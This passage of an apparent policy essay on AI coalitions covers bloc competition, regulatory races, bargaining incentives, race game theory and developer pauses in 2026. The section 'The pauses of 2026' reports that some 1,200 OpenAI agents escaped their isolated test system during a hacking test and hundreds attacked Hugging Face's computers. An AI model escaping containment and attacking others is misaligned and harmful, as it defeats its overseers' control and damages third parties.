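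A real test would come if a US-led coalition introduced a training limit and the China-led WAICO didn't. Ethiopia would give up very little by accepting the limit, so avoiding it would be a poor reason to choose China. The limit might matter more to Brazil or Indonesia. All three might prefer the bloc with fewer checks on who rents their data centres, because inspections cost money and can drive customers away.

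Washington has intensified the competition between blocs by telling Pax Silica partners that they cannot also take a substantive part in initiatives with a competing vision. A lax bloc can draw members away from a strict one if countries must choose between them, whereas countries that belonged to both would still be bound by the stricter rules. A coalition could therefore drop the exclusivity demand and instead require a few minimum duties in every tier, such as customer checks, incident reports and a ban on hosting unapproved training runs. It could offer better access to members that take on more duties, but excuse none from the minimum.

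### Members that enforce weakly

Members could also undercut one another on safety standards, since lax supervision can attract data centres while most of the harm falls abroad. If one member inspects lightly, its neighbours risk losing business unless they do the same.

Shipping gives the clearest evidence. Owners can register ships in countries where they neither live nor trade, and many have chosen registries with low taxes and light rules. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands together register more than two-fifths of the world's merchant tonnage. Corporate taxes have also fallen, from an average of about 28% in 2000 to about 21% in the early 2020s across more than a hundred countries and territories.

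Governments have found partial remedies for lax ship registries and tax competition. European maritime authorities agreed in 1982 to inspect visiting ships whatever flag they flew, and they can detain dangerous ones, so a lax registry doesn't protect an owner who needs to unload in Rotterdam. In 2021 more than 130 countries and territories agreed on a 15% minimum tax for large multinationals, but in 2025 the G7 agreed to exempt American-owned companies from central parts of it. Common minimums can work, though the most powerful member may secure an exception.

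An AI coalition could copy the ports by making access to its market depend on how a developer trained its model, wherever the training took place. It could also send inspectors from other members to each data centre, so that a host government could not attract business by failing to enforce the rules.

### When a large market raises standards

Competition between regulators can also raise standards. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995), after the state's strict limits on car pollution. Carmakers met the limits so they could sell in California, several other states adopted its rules, and companies that already met them had less reason to oppose their spread. The legal scholar Anu Bradford described a similar "Brussels effect" in 2012, in which companies follow European Union rules worldwide because making two versions of a product would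 cost more.

Bradford's argument requires a large market, a capable regulator willing to set strict rules, customers who can't easily move, and a product that is expensive to make in different versions for different markets. Much of this applies to AI. A company can train a model in whichever country has the lightest rules, but customers such as Europe's hospitals and banks will still be in Europe. Rules on selling a model are therefore harder to escape than rules on training it. The EU's AI Act already covers models sold in the EU, wherever their developers are based.

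However, digital products can be easy to divide by market. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next image-and-text models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. Companies can also sell one version in a strict market and a different one elsewhere. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality during the June 2026 cut-off. If developers learn to do so, strict rules in one market will have less effect in others.

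A coalition that contained most of the world's paying customers would be in a strong position to raise safety standards. But tiers could weaken that position if developers used them to identify where they could sell a less safe version. Safety tests should therefore be the same for every tier, even if the amount of access differs.

### Starting a programme in order to sell it

Better terms for countries with frontier programmes would also reward governments for starting programmes just to bargain them away. Suppose good standing is worth 10 to a government, and the terms it could negotiate with a frontier programme are worth 30. If a convincing programme costs 12, starting one brings a net 18, compared with 10 for behaving well from the beginning.

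Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022) gives a formal reason to expect this. In their model, a leader shares some of its discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue the most powerful technology. The leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap stays constant and the laggard can still threaten to race if the sharing stops.

When the stakes are high, this bargain may work only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, both sides cooperate when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If it is only one behind, it would rather race, and if it is three or more behind, the leader no longer finds it worthwhile to share. A country slightly too far behind would have a reason to catch up just enough to get an offer. Paying laggards in cash may not solve the problem, because the leader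 can stop paying once its lead is safe, and a laggard that expects this won't agree.

The history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty fits part of this account. Stafford and Trager argue that the superpowers agreed to help with civilian nuclear technology because several states could have built weapons within a decade. This shows that a threat can improve an offer, but not that governments start programmes to get a better one. North Korea's 1994 deal for fuel oil and reactors is also ambiguous evidence, because the country had strong military reasons to want a bomb.

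The best evidence of the perverse incentive comes from carbon markets. In 2015 Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found that Russian chemical plants had produced much more of certain waste gases once they could earn credits for destroying them. But a company can increase its waste more easily than a government can build a frontier laboratory, so the effect in AI would probably be limited to middle powers and to projects that look more serious than they are.

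The coalition could remove much of the incentive to expand programmes for more compensation by basing any payment on the programmes that existed at a date before negotiations began. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly used a 1967 cut-off to define nuclear-weapon states. Later benefits could depend on population or on duties performed rather than on the threat a country posed. The leading state has least reason to offer benefits to countries that don't threaten it, but it might still do so to prevent accidents and misuse in places where it can't enforce the rules.

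### Whether a lead buys time

The dispute over racing is sharpest when a government builds a coalition to get ahead. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the reasons for trying to win a race to superintelligence are also reasons not to start it. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals that care about survival have a reason to attack before the leader gets it. A race would also make developers more likely to lose control of their systems, and would threaten democracy even in the country that won.

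They therefore call this a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. The illustrative numbers below give the value of each outcome to one country.

| This country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
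| Race | 3 | 2 |

Holding back is the better choice here if the rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. Inspections could raise that likelihood, while a visible government drive for a lead would lower it. If racing while the rival held back were worth 5 instead of 3, the country would do better by racing whatever the rival did, so trusting the rival would not change its choice.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about how good victory would be. A government that thinks its developers can control superintelligence will put a high value on winning alone. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that supporters of racing may overestimate this benefit, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, countries can keep racing however terrible the shared catastrophe would be, if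 the winner's advantage is large enough. Mutual fear of catastrophe may not be enough to restrain anyone unless a coalition also reduces what the winner would gain.

Supporters of a joint project reply that a large lead makes a pause possible, and the race model supports this. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to 1. With an enmity of 0.5, a leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8.

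But the plan could fail under the same formula. Suppose a government drive increases the lead to 0.6 and frightens the rival so much that both sides' enmity rises to 1. The leader is then further ahead than before, but its safety level falls to 0.6.

A lead is also hard to preserve until it is needed. A rival 12 months behind would reach the leader's present position in eight months if it worked 50% faster. Forethought's plan would also speed up the coalition's own development. If that brought AGI nine months sooner and then allowed a six-month pause, the world would have three fewer months to prepare. The six months might still be more valuable than the nine lost, because researchers could study the actual system.

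### The pauses of 2026

Developers did slow down in 2026, though none had an overwhelming advantage when it did. In July, during a test of hacking skills, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped the isolated system meant to contain them, and hundreds attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it intended to release. It was also keeping its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

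The pause is evidence against the most pessimistic race models, in which nobody dares to stop. It also supports distinguishing between kinds of information, since learning that a competitor is close may encourage corner-cutting, while learning that one's own system has escaped can encourage caution. However, the pause was short, and a highly public accident prompted it.

Developers don't think they can rely on acting alone. More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement urging the US government to help develop international tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. It asks for the ability to slow down but does not call for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Some signatories had serious doubts. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good,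 but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

On 12 September Dario Amodei called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordination within the industry, and eventually global agreements. Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him the same day. Trump rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. Courts could also treat an agreement among competing American companies to slow down as an illegal restriction of output. The law firm Holland & Knight advises companies to involve the government and suggests that Congress may need to create an exemption. A coalition of governments could provide that legal cover and bind companies that refuse to join such an agreement.

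The strongest evidence of restraint came later, on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training run for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). He said that no accident had prompted the delay and that it would give the company time to improve its safeguards. Smaller research projects continued, so the delay would set Anthropic back somewhat less than six weeks.

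Six weeks is also about 45% of the 93-day lead that Raschka estimated the best proprietary models had over Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's lead over its American competitors is probably even shorter. A company in a close race was therefore willing to give up some time without having a monopoly. This weakens the claim that a company can pause only if it has a commanding lead, but it does not show that a company would pause for the many months a serious alignment problem might require.

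Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before developers could use a much stronger model to help build its successors, with limited exceptions for safety work, as UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports. If only American companies had to wait, Chinese developers could close part of the gap with every new generation. Each wait would delay American companies by less than its full length because other work could continue, but repeated waits would give Washington a growing reason to demand the same from China.

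On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of tier, in which companies would have to prove they could control the risks at one level of capability before moving to the next. Altman and Brockman did not specify what the government should do or how to punish a company that moved on without that proof. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the calls for a slowdown, which could reduce demand for his company's chips.

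A coalition could combine capability tiers with country tiers, deciding how powerful a model anyone may build separately from who may use it. A country then could not bargain for a looser safety rule by threatening to leave. Limits on model power would slow the race only if they also covered the leading country and its closest rival, and neither the United States nor China has yet accepted any limit on training.
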